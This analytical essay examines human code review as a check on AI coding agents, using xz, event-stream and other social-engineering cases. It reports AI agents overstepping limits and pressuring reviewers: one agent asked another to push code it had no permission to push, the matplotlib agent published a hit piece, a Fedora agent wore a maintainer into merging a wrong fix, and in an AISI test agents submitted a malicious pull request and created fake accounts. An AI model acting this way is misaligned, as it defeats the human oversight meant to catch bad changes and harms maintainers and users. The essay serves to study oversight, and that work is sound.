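# Human code review as oversight of AI agents that can win over reviewers

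## What approving a code change means, and why it is used to oversee AI agents

In code review, a second person examines a change to software before the project accepts it. The reviewer usually finishes by recording an approval, which states that the change may go ahead. Companies and volunteer projects adopted code review to keep colleagues' mistakes out of shared code. They now also use it to check the work of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or an account on a code-hosting site. Unlike an automated test, a reviewer may judge the same code differently depending on who wrote it, because the reviewer reads the author's explanations, answers their messages and remembers their earlier work.

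### From proposal to release

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong date on some invoices, and Ana, a programmer there, has a six-line fix. She makes the edit on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and saves it there as a commit. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code, submitted for others to review before anyone accepts it. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, the pull request gets its own page. Ana's description of the change is at the top, and reviewers go from there to the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. Most reviewers therefore read the author's description before they read the code.

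Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the proposed change. A pass means that the cases someone wrote tests for still work. Meanwhile Ben, a colleague, reads the diff and comments on one line, asking what happens to invoices dated 29 February. Ana answers with a second commit, and Ben approves.

A maintainer, someone responsible for the project who can accept or refuse changes, then merges the pull request, which adds Ana's lines to the shared code. Many projects use branch protection, repository settings that block a merge until conditions such as a set number of approvals are met. Some people also have commit access, which lets them change the code directly, often without anyone else's approval. Users don't get the change until the release, when the project publishes a new version or puts the code on its live servers.

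A real change leaves less of a record than this story suggests. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of merges at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead, and picks out one pull request of about median size. It changed 922 lines, and its four commits carried markers of an AI agent's involvement. The required test passed. A script added a commit to bring the branch up to date, a reviewer's account approved that final revision, the test passed again, and the merge followed 0.7 minutes later. GitHub stored the author, the approving account, the approved revision, the test result and the time of the merge, but not who had decided to approve the change or what that person had read.

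This gap had consequences at Bashi AI. In the last two weeks of the study, 263 pull requests (excluding those from automated bots) were merged into the main branch, each with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only such approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which and cannot now tell them apart. This is one company with three engineers, so the 27% can't be generalized to others. But any team whose agents work through people's accounts could produce the same kind of record, and an outsider would read it as evidence that two people had looked at each change.

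### What review was for

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists the steps as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, which together took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Few teams work that way today. In 2013 the researchers Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird popularised the term "modern code review" for the lighter practice that replaced it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) quotes them as defining this practice as informal, tool-based and regular.

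In a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers, cited in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), finding defects was the main reason for reviewing code. However, Bacchelli and Bird found, in Monperrus's summary, that most review comments are style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. A later Microsoft study concluded that reviews at the company do not catch deep errors of logic. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that even after a good comment, the author may repair the fault only in part, or someone may undo the repair later.

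Teams kept reviewing anyway because it had other benefits. Reviewers enforce the project's conventions, learn parts of the code they did not write, and find out what their colleagues are working on. *Code Review as Decision-Making* lists several more benefits, including shared ownership of the code, a record of why a decision was made, and a way to assess teams.

None of these lists includes catching an author who means harm. Security reviewers do look for vulnerabilities, but mostly for ones that a colleague introduced by accident. That focus was sensible when the author was nearly always an employee or a known volunteer with a reputation to protect. As a result, the habits reviewers have formed over decades suit a cooperative author. Ben asked Ana about 29 February because he assumed she had overlooked it, and when she explained, he believed her.

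### Why the same step now checks AI agents

Agents write much of the code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The figure counts first drafts rather than lines of code, and only agents that GitHub could detect, so the company treats it as a minimum. The share is higher inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it afterwards.

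Nobody can watch every step of an agent's work, which may involve hundreds of commands before a change is finished. The pull request presents the result as a single proposed change that a person can read and reject. The change doesn't affect users until it is merged, so rejecting it loses little beyond the work that went into it. Companies also already had a review process for code written by their staff, so a company that wanted a human check on its agents could use the same process.

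Data from five repositories in early 2025 suggest that approval largely determines whether an agent's pull request is merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests from those repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. The projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without such an approval, only 12% of the agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of the humans', mostly because the human authors merged their own.

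Human review has also caught an agent trying to get around its limits. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent at the company that could diagnose faults in running systems but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted a second agent, which could write code, on the company's chat system and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told it to do this, and a human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that limits belong on what an agent can access and do, since its instructions had not stopped it. This is a company's account of its own controls, and it does not report any attempt by the second agent to win over the reviewer.

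Monperrus thinks human review of agents' code is a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors that are hard to find by reading a diff. The reviewer approves the change because the code looks correct and the tests pass. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue, which pushes reviewers further towards rubber-stamping, or approving a change without examining it. Monperrus would have independent agents review agents' code and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. The paper reports no new experiment, and its argument is about honest errors, so it leaves open how well a reviewer would judge code when its author argues back. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, gives some support for the claim about the queue, reporting a survey of 377 engineers and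 engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a company that sells AI review tools paid for the survey.

Practice has already moved some way in Monperrus's direction. When Anthropic released an AI reviewer in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* promised that the reviewer would not approve pull requests: "that's still a human call". According to Clinton's later account, the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and people check a sample of the automated approvals elsewhere. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's own AI reviewer give an approval that counts towards the required number, though the setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The code that people still approve is therefore increasingly the code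 an organisation has judged most important, where a mistaken approval does the most damage.

### Read, notice, refuse

A human approver stops a bad change only if three things happen. Someone has to read it. Having read it, that person has to notice the fault. And having noticed, they have to refuse, despite whatever the author says in its favour. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of stopping the change is the product of three probabilities:

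P(stopped) = P(read) × P(notice, if read) × P(refuse, if noticed)

Take some invented figures. Say a person reads 80% of changes properly, notices the fault in half of the bad ones they read, and holds firm nine times out of ten after noticing. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

and 64% of bad changes get through, although two of the three figures look respectable. The weakest figure limits the rest. A reviewer who never gave way after noticing a fault would raise the total only to 0.40, while one who noticed every fault would raise it to 0.72. Losses multiply too: if a persuasive author cut the chance of refusal from 0.9 to 0.45, the total would fall to 0.18.

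If the author can try three times, a refusal has no consequence, and each attempt is independent, the chance that reviewers stop all three is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or a little under 5%. The chance that at least one gets through is about 95%. If the project instead bars the author for good after the first refusal, the author can get something through only by succeeding on the first attempt, so the chance stays at 64%. A rule about what happens after a refusal can matter as much here as a better reviewer.

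Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A reviewer who has just caught something may read the next attempt more carefully, which would lower the 95%, or may be worn out by repeated arguments, which would raise it. An author who can return under another name avoids being barred.

The three probabilities are hard to estimate, and the available figures rarely measure them directly. On whether reviewers read the change, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on most of the agent-written pull requests it studied, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a trace. On whether reviewers notice problems, 26% of the respondents in Kerner's report were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, but this measures their confidence rather than how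 often they notice problems.

The most encouraging result is about reviewers' willingness to block a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When some doubt remained, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. People seem more willing to block AI-written changes, or at least to say they would. But the question covered only remaining doubt, with no author pressing for approval, and more than half would still not block the AI-written change.

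### Winning one argument, or earning trust

An author can influence a reviewer during the review of a single change by insisting that a flagged line is harmless, pleading urgency, or using sockpuppets, which are fake accounts that make one party look like several independent people. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real project. These tactics mainly affect whether the reviewer refuses the change, although a reassuring description can also make the reviewer less likely to notice a fault.

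Cultivating a reviewer takes longer. The author builds trust, typically with useful and harmless work, so that people examine all later changes less closely and notice less, or approve them without examining them at all. If the author eventually gains a role with commit access, there may be no reviewer left to refuse a change, as users of the compression tool xz learned in 2024 after a patient contributor had become a maintainer. Both methods are social engineering when they use deception or pressure to get a person to grant access or approval that they would otherwise withhold.

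An agent that submits code through a person's account benefits from the record that person has earned. Earlier research that Rahman and colleagues review links the acceptance of a pull request to its author's contribution history. Their own respondents gave an author's track record less weight when the author was an AI, and more weight to the expertise of the human who had prompted it and to whether the change was limited in size. This should make it harder for an agent to win over reviewers by building a record, but only if they know that an agent wrote the code. A change is agent-written if an agent mainly produced its code, whoever submitted it, so reviewers may not be able to tell from the account. At Bashi, for example, AI agents opened, approved and merged pull requests through people's accounts.

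Reviewers should change their minds when the author is right, and a long run of good work is a fair reason to expect more of it. But a contributor who is building a maintainer's trust to get a harmful change approved may look exactly like a reliable one until that change arrives. An experiment showing that an AI system changed a reviewer's mind is therefore weak evidence about oversight unless the experimenters know that the code change was bad.

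The narrower question for the evidence is how often a human reviewer still reads a bad change, notices the fault and refuses it when its author can argue, apply pressure, invent supporters or spend months earning trust. A second question is what the author loses when the reviewer refuses.

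## Case reports: people who won maintainers' trust and abused it

Attackers won maintainers' trust well before AI agents could write software. Some did so in open-source projects, which publish their code and often their discussions, so outsiders can follow what happened almost message by message. The most complete record is of the attack on xz Utils, a small set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes.

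### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz since 2009. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Google researcher Russ Cox, begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list. A patch is a file containing a proposed change, the mailing-list equivalent of a pull request. This patch added a settings file for text editors. Jia Tan sent more, and Collin first merged one in February 2022. Cox considers these early patches harmless even in hindsight. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code and, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), did so reasonably well even when the code was complicated.

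The complaints started in late April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar wrote on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May an account with another new name, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were so limited that something had to change. He added that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a bigger role.

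Kumar wrote on 7 June that the project would make no progress until it had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then used the disclosure to argue that Collin should know his limits and hand over one of the two versions. A day later Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't commit the waiting patch directly. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

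The promotion took another six months. Jia Tan began speaking for the project about its next release, joined its GitHub organisation in October, and by the end of November was receiving mail at the project's contact address alongside Collin. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly, which is the first firm evidence of commit access. In March 2023 Jia Tan built and published a release. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations. Such work attracts little scrutiny and keeps a contributor's name in the project's history.

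On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged most of the code for a backdoor, and a day later published version 5.6.0, which contained the rest. The backdoor would have let anyone with the matching secret key run commands on affected Linux machines without logging in.

The release still had to get into Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which is how users mostly get xz. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer, and in late March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to take the newer version, 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts backed the request within a day or so. A Debian contributor objected that only the package's own maintainer should make so large an update. According to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, one of the accounts replied that fixing a bug mattered more than debating policy. Debian took the update the same day.

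Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor because it slowed logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a security mailing list, Freund (2024) described several weeks of odd symptoms on a Debian system, including remote logins that used too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it, and Freund traced the difference to xz. Debian withdrew the compromised release on 28 March, 34 days after Jia Tan had merged the first malicious files. By then it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

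### Why review did not stop it

By 2024 Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval, and even a volunteer who read the repository out of interest would have missed part of the backdoor. Collin explains on Tukaani, the website of his projects, that the piece that activated the backdoor was never in the repository, only in the packaged release that Jia Tan had built and signed. The chance that a second person would read that piece before release was therefore close to zero, however observant or stubborn that person was. Reproducible builds address this gap by letting outsiders check that a release matches its published source.

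Collin does seem to have handled two relevant changes himself. In June 2023 he reworked and accepted a speed improvement from Hans Jansen that the backdoor later relied on. Cox allows that this change could have been innocent, and a reviewer judging it on its merits had no obvious reason to refuse it. The other change, from 28 February 2024, contained an error that disabled a security feature in xz, and the repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks he probably missed the error, though someone could have forged the entry. If Cox is right, Collin made an ordinary oversight in handling a change from a colleague of two years.

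Reviewers, however, were right to approve the early patches. Collin could have studied every line Jia Tan sent in 2021 and 2022 and still have approved all of it. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024, and conclude that Jia Tan's earlier behaviour often looked no different from that of a keen and skilled volunteer. Giving Jia Tan commit access was the decision that mattered, and projects usually base that decision on a contributor's past work.

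### Who ran the accounts

Records show the messages, their dates and the addresses behind them, and that Jia Tan's account merged the malicious files and signed the releases. The claim that Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets is an inference, though a strong one. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the addresses never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data, or again on the xz list. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, adds that the accounts made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports the sockpuppet theory as the common view. However, Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. They also found eight new people on the mailing list during that period, only two of whom pressed Collin to do more, so being new and short-lived is weak evidence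 by itself that an account is a sockpuppet.

Securelist gives three explanations that fit the record. A small team may have planned the whole operation, or one person may have played all the parts. The third possibility is that Jia Tan was a real volunteer who earned the role honestly, the 2022 complaints were a coincidence, and a team won Jia Tan over in early 2024. The malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan had not usually worked, which could mean that somebody else had begun using the account or that the same person was in a hurry. The third explanation would change the lesson of the case, because it would mean Collin judged the newcomer correctly. But it fits poorly with the actions of Hans Jansen, who supplied a useful component in June 2023 and returned nine months later to promote the finished release. Przymus and Durieux, however, consider it unclear whether the 2023 change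 was part of the attack.

Nobody has established who was behind it. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that nothing yet pointed to a state, a hacking group or a lone developer. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) guessed that a few commits with unusual time zones indicated visits to an intelligence agency. Another developer replied that Collin had committed many of those himself. More than two years later, *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, still describes the operator as unidentified.

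It is also hard to tell how much the pressure contributed. Cox writes that it worked, and the order of events is consistent with that. But Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and the first sign of commit access came six months after the last of them. An overworked volunteer with a capable helper might have granted that access without pressure. Much of the relationship developed in private messages, and Collin has not finished the article he planned about how the backdoor got in. The xz case is therefore good evidence that a patient author can obtain commit access, but weaker evidence that invented supporters secured it.

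### event-stream, 2018

In 2018, an attacker took over event-stream with far less effort. This JavaScript library had more than 1.5 million downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it. According to Hillel Wayne, Tarr made his last significant contribution in 2014 and afterwards only merged other people's changes.

A user named right9ctrl then offered to take over event-stream. Tarr agreed because he was unpaid, no longer enjoyed the work and had no use for the library, as he explained in iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. Snyk reports that right9ctrl received full publishing rights and that Tarr later confirmed he no longer had any. On 9 September 2018, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, which carried the malicious code. npm's security team heard of it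 eleven weeks later, on 26 November, according to the company's *Details about the event-stream incident*. npm then removed the malicious package and took over event-stream.

Accounts differ on how much trust right9ctrl had to earn. *Compromised npm Package* reports that the attacker made a series of meaningful contributions, while Tarr, in his own explanation, emphasizes an email and his wish to be rid of the job. Either way, it took far less effort than the xz attack. None of the three steps of review could work, because after the handover the new owner needed nobody's approval.

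Not every such handover is a warning sign. In another post, npm compares event-stream with koa-router, a package whose maintainer offered it for sale and then passed it to a new owner. npm knew of no malicious code in koa-router after the transfer. Volunteers lose interest, and a project that no one else is allowed to take over will eventually have no maintainer.

### Approaches that maintainers resisted

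In April 2024, soon after the xz backdoor was disclosed, two open-source foundations warned that it might not be an isolated case. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe similar emails sent to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders used different names and overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. They urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in a popular project but gave no specifics, and they asked to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. The foundation gave none of them privileged access. Its team saw a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects it does not host, and alerted those projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

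The foundations saw a strong resemblance to xz. Bachmeyer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, objected that Jia Tan had contributed patches for a long time before asking for anything, while these senders wanted access at the start. Bachmeyer thought they were ordinary criminals copying a technique without the patience for it, which seems the better reading. The alert mentions no harmful code, so we can only guess what the senders intended, and the episode shows only that a foundation can refuse a crude request. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam concede that their recommended practices will not stop a persistent social engineer. Still, one of those practices would have applied directly to xz, which is to have a second developer review even a maintainer's own changes where possible.

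F-Droid, an app store for Android, came closer to harm. Its developer Hans-Christoph Steiner recalled the episode in 2024, Risky Business News dates it to June 2020, and 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* follows the discussion thread. A new contributor offered a better search function, which users had long wanted, and pushed for months to have it merged. Other accounts joined in, one arguing that the change only had to be better than the existing search and that turning it down would discourage newcomers. Steiner replied that the search had been poor from the beginning, so there was no crisis and the project had time to get it right. The contributor eventually gave up in anger. When Steiner was able to audit the code, he found a flaw that would have let an attacker inject commands into the app's database.

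When Steiner refused to hurry, he did not yet know of any flaw, and his objections had been about quality. The pressure therefore threatened to stop him from reading the code. If he had given in, the project would have merged the change without an audit, and he would have had no chance to spot the flaw.

Nobody has shown that the flaw was deliberate. Steiner was unsure at the time, but by 2024 he leaned towards an attack, because the contributor had deleted the account in response to the review and so many unfamiliar accounts had taken an interest. SecurityWeek's *XZ Utils Backdoor Attack Brings Another Similar Incident to Light* notes that others thought it was an honest mistake. The deletion doesn't settle the question, since the contributor had already announced that they were leaving in frustration. The answer matters less for oversight than it might seem, because impatient people who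 sincerely believe in their code can push a reviewer towards the same error as an attacker would.

### Stolen accounts and other cases from 2025 and 2026

Tarr and Collin each chose to give a stranger a role, but an attacker who steals an account gets the same access without anyone making that choice. In September 2025 a phishing email led a developer to a fake npm login page, and the thieves used the account to add malicious code to at least 18 popular packages, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. They were after cryptocurrency, and defenders seem to have contained the attack quickly. Better judgement in code review would not have helped, because the developer was deceived about a website, not about a contributor or a change, and the malicious versions went out under a trusted name without review.

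In 2026, attackers won the trust of a maintainer of Axios, another JavaScript library, and then stole his access. According to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*, they were North Korean hackers who spent weeks building a relationship with him through a fake company and a fake Slack workspace. During a staged video call, he installed what looked like a routine update, which gave them his access. They used it to put malware into packages with more than 100 million weekly downloads. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, quotes the maintainer's remark that everything "looked legit and was done in a professional manner".

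The same group approached other maintainers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of them, Wessman, twice declined to run what the callers asked him to run, and that they then deleted the conversation and disappeared. On 7 April 2026, *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack* (Robinson, 2026) warned open-source developers about an active campaign of this type. In these cases the attackers took weeks to build real trust, but they used it to get software onto a maintainer's computer and did not ask the maintainers to approve a code change.

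The July 2025 attack on *is*, a small npm package, combined theft and persuasion. The attacker hijacked the account of a former maintainer, whom npm no longer listed as an owner of the package. According to StepSecurity, the attacker then posed as that person and told a current maintainer, Jordan Harband, that npm had removed them over a missing security setting. Someone on the project trusted the former maintainer's reputation and restored the account's access. Socket later confirmed two malicious versions.

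In one recent case, an attacker with no reputation still got through review. On 17 June 2025 a GitHub user opened a pull request to modernise ETHcode, a tool for writing programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The tool had not been updated for more than six months. ReversingLabs, a security company, found that the user's account had been created the same day. The pull request contained 43 commits and changed about 4,000 lines, two of which compromised the tool. A member of the project and GitHub's AI reviewer both reviewed it. They asked for minor changes but found nothing suspicious, and the pull request was merged. Nearly 6,000 installations were exposed before Microsoft removed the tool from its marketplace on 26 June.

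Two reviewers looked at the ETHcode change and missed the attack, partly because the change was large and perhaps also because a friendly description presented it as overdue work. Compared with xz, the case suggests that an attacker may not need two years of patience when a large pull request that looks helpful is enough. The ETHcode attacker also risked much less. If the reviewers had refused the change, its author would have lost an account that was a few hours old, while Jia Tan risked more than two years of work on a single release and lost that work.

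### How far the cases can be trusted

This is a handful of incidents, and most of them are public because someone discovered the harm. They give no idea of how often such attempts succeed. The number of discovered successes is roughly

attempts × chance of success × chance of discovery

and only the result is visible. With invented figures, 500 attempts with a 2% chance of success and a 50% chance of discovery would give five known cases. So would ten attempts that all succeeded, with the same chance of discovery. Maintainers turn away 98% of attackers in the first world and none in the second, yet both would produce the same headlines.

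Failed attempts are especially likely to go unrecorded. Steiner told the F-Droid story publicly about four years afterwards, because xz had reminded him of it. A maintainer who ignores a pushy stranger usually has no reason to write about it, and may never learn whether the stranger meant harm. Undetected successes are missing from the record altogether. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's. Such a search would also turn up many honest enthusiasts. Researchers can know the number of attempts from the start only if they make the attempts themselves, as a University of Minnesota team did with its flawed patches to the Linux kernel.

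Hindsight also distorts the cases. Once readers know how xz ended, a helpful translation looks like part of a plan. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge this risk in their own work and tried to reduce it by having several researchers interpret the data independently. They also caution that xz was unusual because many systems depended on it critically and it had very few maintainers. A company with paid staff and several reviewers for each change might fare better, or might fail in ways that volunteer projects do not.

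All of these attackers appear to have been people, and the effort they needed may be what applies least to AI agents. Someone had to keep up the Jia Tan identity for more than two years. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan already used automatic translation to produce some of the contributions, and they expect language models to make a credible record even easier to build. They suggest crediting automated work to the tool that produced it, so that it doesn't add to a person's standing. The maintainers' situations are more directly relevant to AI agents. Collin was exhausted, Tarr was bored and the ETHcode project was dormant, and in each case the maintainers would have been just as open to a useful offer from a machine.

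The openness of the xz project helped mainly after the attack. Defenders of open source can fairly say that the attack is so well understood because the project worked in public. Researchers could date each complaint and each merge, and Przymus and Durieux published their data for others to check. Freund, who does not work on xz, could compare the release with its source and show what had changed. An outsider could do little of this for a company's private code. But for 34 days anyone could have read most of the backdoor in the public repository, and the alarm came from Freund only because he was trying to find out why a login took half a second too long.

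## Case reports: AI agents that put pressure on real reviewers

Whoever ran the Jia Tan account took more than a year to gain commit access to xz and over two years to attack it. In 2026 AI agents began pressing maintainers to accept code, and the best-documented cases took between a few hours and seven weeks. Judging by the records, the agents mostly used faster and cruder pressure than the xz attacker, who cultivated a reviewer, but in one case it still got a wrong change merged.

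### matplotlib, February 2026

Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, depends on volunteers such as Scott Shambaugh to review changes. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to the library. The request offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a person to take part in any new contribution and show that they understand it.

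The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It attributed his refusal to insecurity and called it prejudice. In a second post, whose title mentions "two hours of war", the agent listed what it had learned, including that a contributor's history can be used to make them look hypocritical.

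The attack failed, and the change stayed out of matplotlib. Shambaugh had refused it under a project rule, not because of a fault in the code, so being right about the speed improvement would not have changed the decision. The agent could only attack the rule and the person applying it. A rule like this saves reviewers from having to win a technical argument with an agent that doesn't tire, although it also turns away some good code. The case therefore tests only whether a reviewer keeps refusing under personal pressure, not whether he would have noticed a bad change.

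A public attack of this kind may affect the next review decision more than the one that provoked it. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, but asked what such an agent could make someone do if it found something damaging about them. Other maintainers who read about the episode might hesitate before closing an agent's pull request, and there would be no record of their hesitation.

About a week later, an anonymous person who claimed to run the agent contacted Shambaugh, who published their account in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The person said the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the agent's post about him before it appeared. This fits Shambaugh's earlier guess that no human had ordered the attack, but the person is anonymous and has a reason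 to play down their part. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who study harmful behaviour by agents in simulations, treat the episode as a real-world warning sign.

The agent's behavior does not resemble an attempt to cultivate Shambaugh's trust. The agent described the pull request as its first to matplotlib and turned hostile as soon as he closed it, whereas an attacker who wanted his trust would have thanked him and sent a better patch.

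### Kai Gritun: 103 pull requests in two weeks

In the same month, the security company Socket reported on an agent known as Kai Gritun. The agent opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories in two weeks, and maintainers merged several of them. In its report, Socket does not accuse the agent of submitting harmful code.

The agent's 103 pull requests were spread across 95 repositories, so at least 87 of them received only one. Hardly any maintainer dealt with the agent often enough to come to trust it from experience. It did build a public record of merged work, which other maintainers could look up before deciding how carefully to read its next change.

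Such a record is useful to a reviewer only if dishonest contributors find it hard to get. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of honest newcomers eventually have ten merged changes, and that only 3% of malicious ones have the patience. Seeing ten merged changes then multiplies the odds that a newcomer is honest by

0.60 ÷ 0.03 = 20

If agents do the work and 60% of malicious newcomers also reach ten merged changes, the factor falls to 1. The reviewer then can't infer anything about the author's intentions from the record, though it is still some evidence of competence. This can happen even if Kai Gritun's operator meant no harm, because the agent showed how little effort it now takes to build a record.

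A record also has practical effects on the platform. For example, once a project has merged a newcomer's first change, GitHub's default hold on the newcomer's automated checks no longer applies in that project. An account's owner could also later decide to misuse it. If the account were stolen or sold, a record built by an agent would make it as useful to the thief or buyer as the hijacked account was in the *is* case.

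Maintainers can fairly defend merging any single good fix, regardless of who wrote it or why. But earlier fixes become a problem if they lead a reviewer to read the next pull request less carefully.

### Fedora, April to May 2026

An agent wore down a reviewer that spring on a project connected to the Linux distribution Fedora. AI Beat (2026) reports that the agent began acting through a contributor's Fedora account on 7 April. Over about seven weeks it filed and reassigned bug reports, and two associated GitHub accounts sent patches to five projects, including Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora.

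Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora, investigated in late May and wrote to the account's owner, copying Fedora's mailing lists. He had found dozens of bugs assigned to someone with no power to fix them, and others closed with comments that only repeated the original report. His most serious finding was that when a maintainer objected to an incorrect fix for Anaconda, the agent kept replying with generated justifications, which in Williamson's words "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

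According to It's FOSS, the Anaconda team later reverted the change, but two related pull requests had already been released in Anaconda 45.5. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that Fedora also revoked the account's group privileges. It's FOSS also reports that the account's owner blamed compromised credentials. If so, the agent was using the owner's name without their consent.

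This case bears more directly on oversight than the other two because the maintainer read the change and raised an objection, but still approved a change that should have been rejected. The approval followed a series of confident explanations, and Williamson later judged the fix to be wrong. One maintainer's experience can't establish how often this happens, and "overwhelmed" is Williamson's reading of the discussion. The maintainer may have found one of the replies convincing or thought the risk was small.

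The exchange was also lopsided, because an agent can produce another page of reasons in seconds, while the maintainer has to check each one against the code. The maintainer can refuse to continue, but that feels unreasonable when the other side is polite and seems to have an answer. Williamson asked the account's owner to make the agent much less autonomous. He wanted a person who understands the subject to review each step before the agent assigned bugs to the owner's account, changed a bug's status or posted confident claims and recommendations. He also wanted generated explanations of why a fix works to be labelled as generated and possibly wrong, unless an expert had carefully checked and edited them.

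This case lasted seven weeks, the longest of the four, and the agent got some changes accepted, so "cultivate" is less far-fetched here. But the agent irritated people more than it reassured them. Any standing it had came from the existing contributor account, and it got the bad fix merged by persisting in one discussion. Another developer, Yanko Kaneti, was the first to raise the alarm, after noticing odd changes in the bug tracker.

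### The AISI incident, July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, discovered the most serious case by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

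A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to solve the challenge through a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, then submitted a malicious pull request. As The Record notes, the maintainers had nothing to do with the test. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run harmful code.

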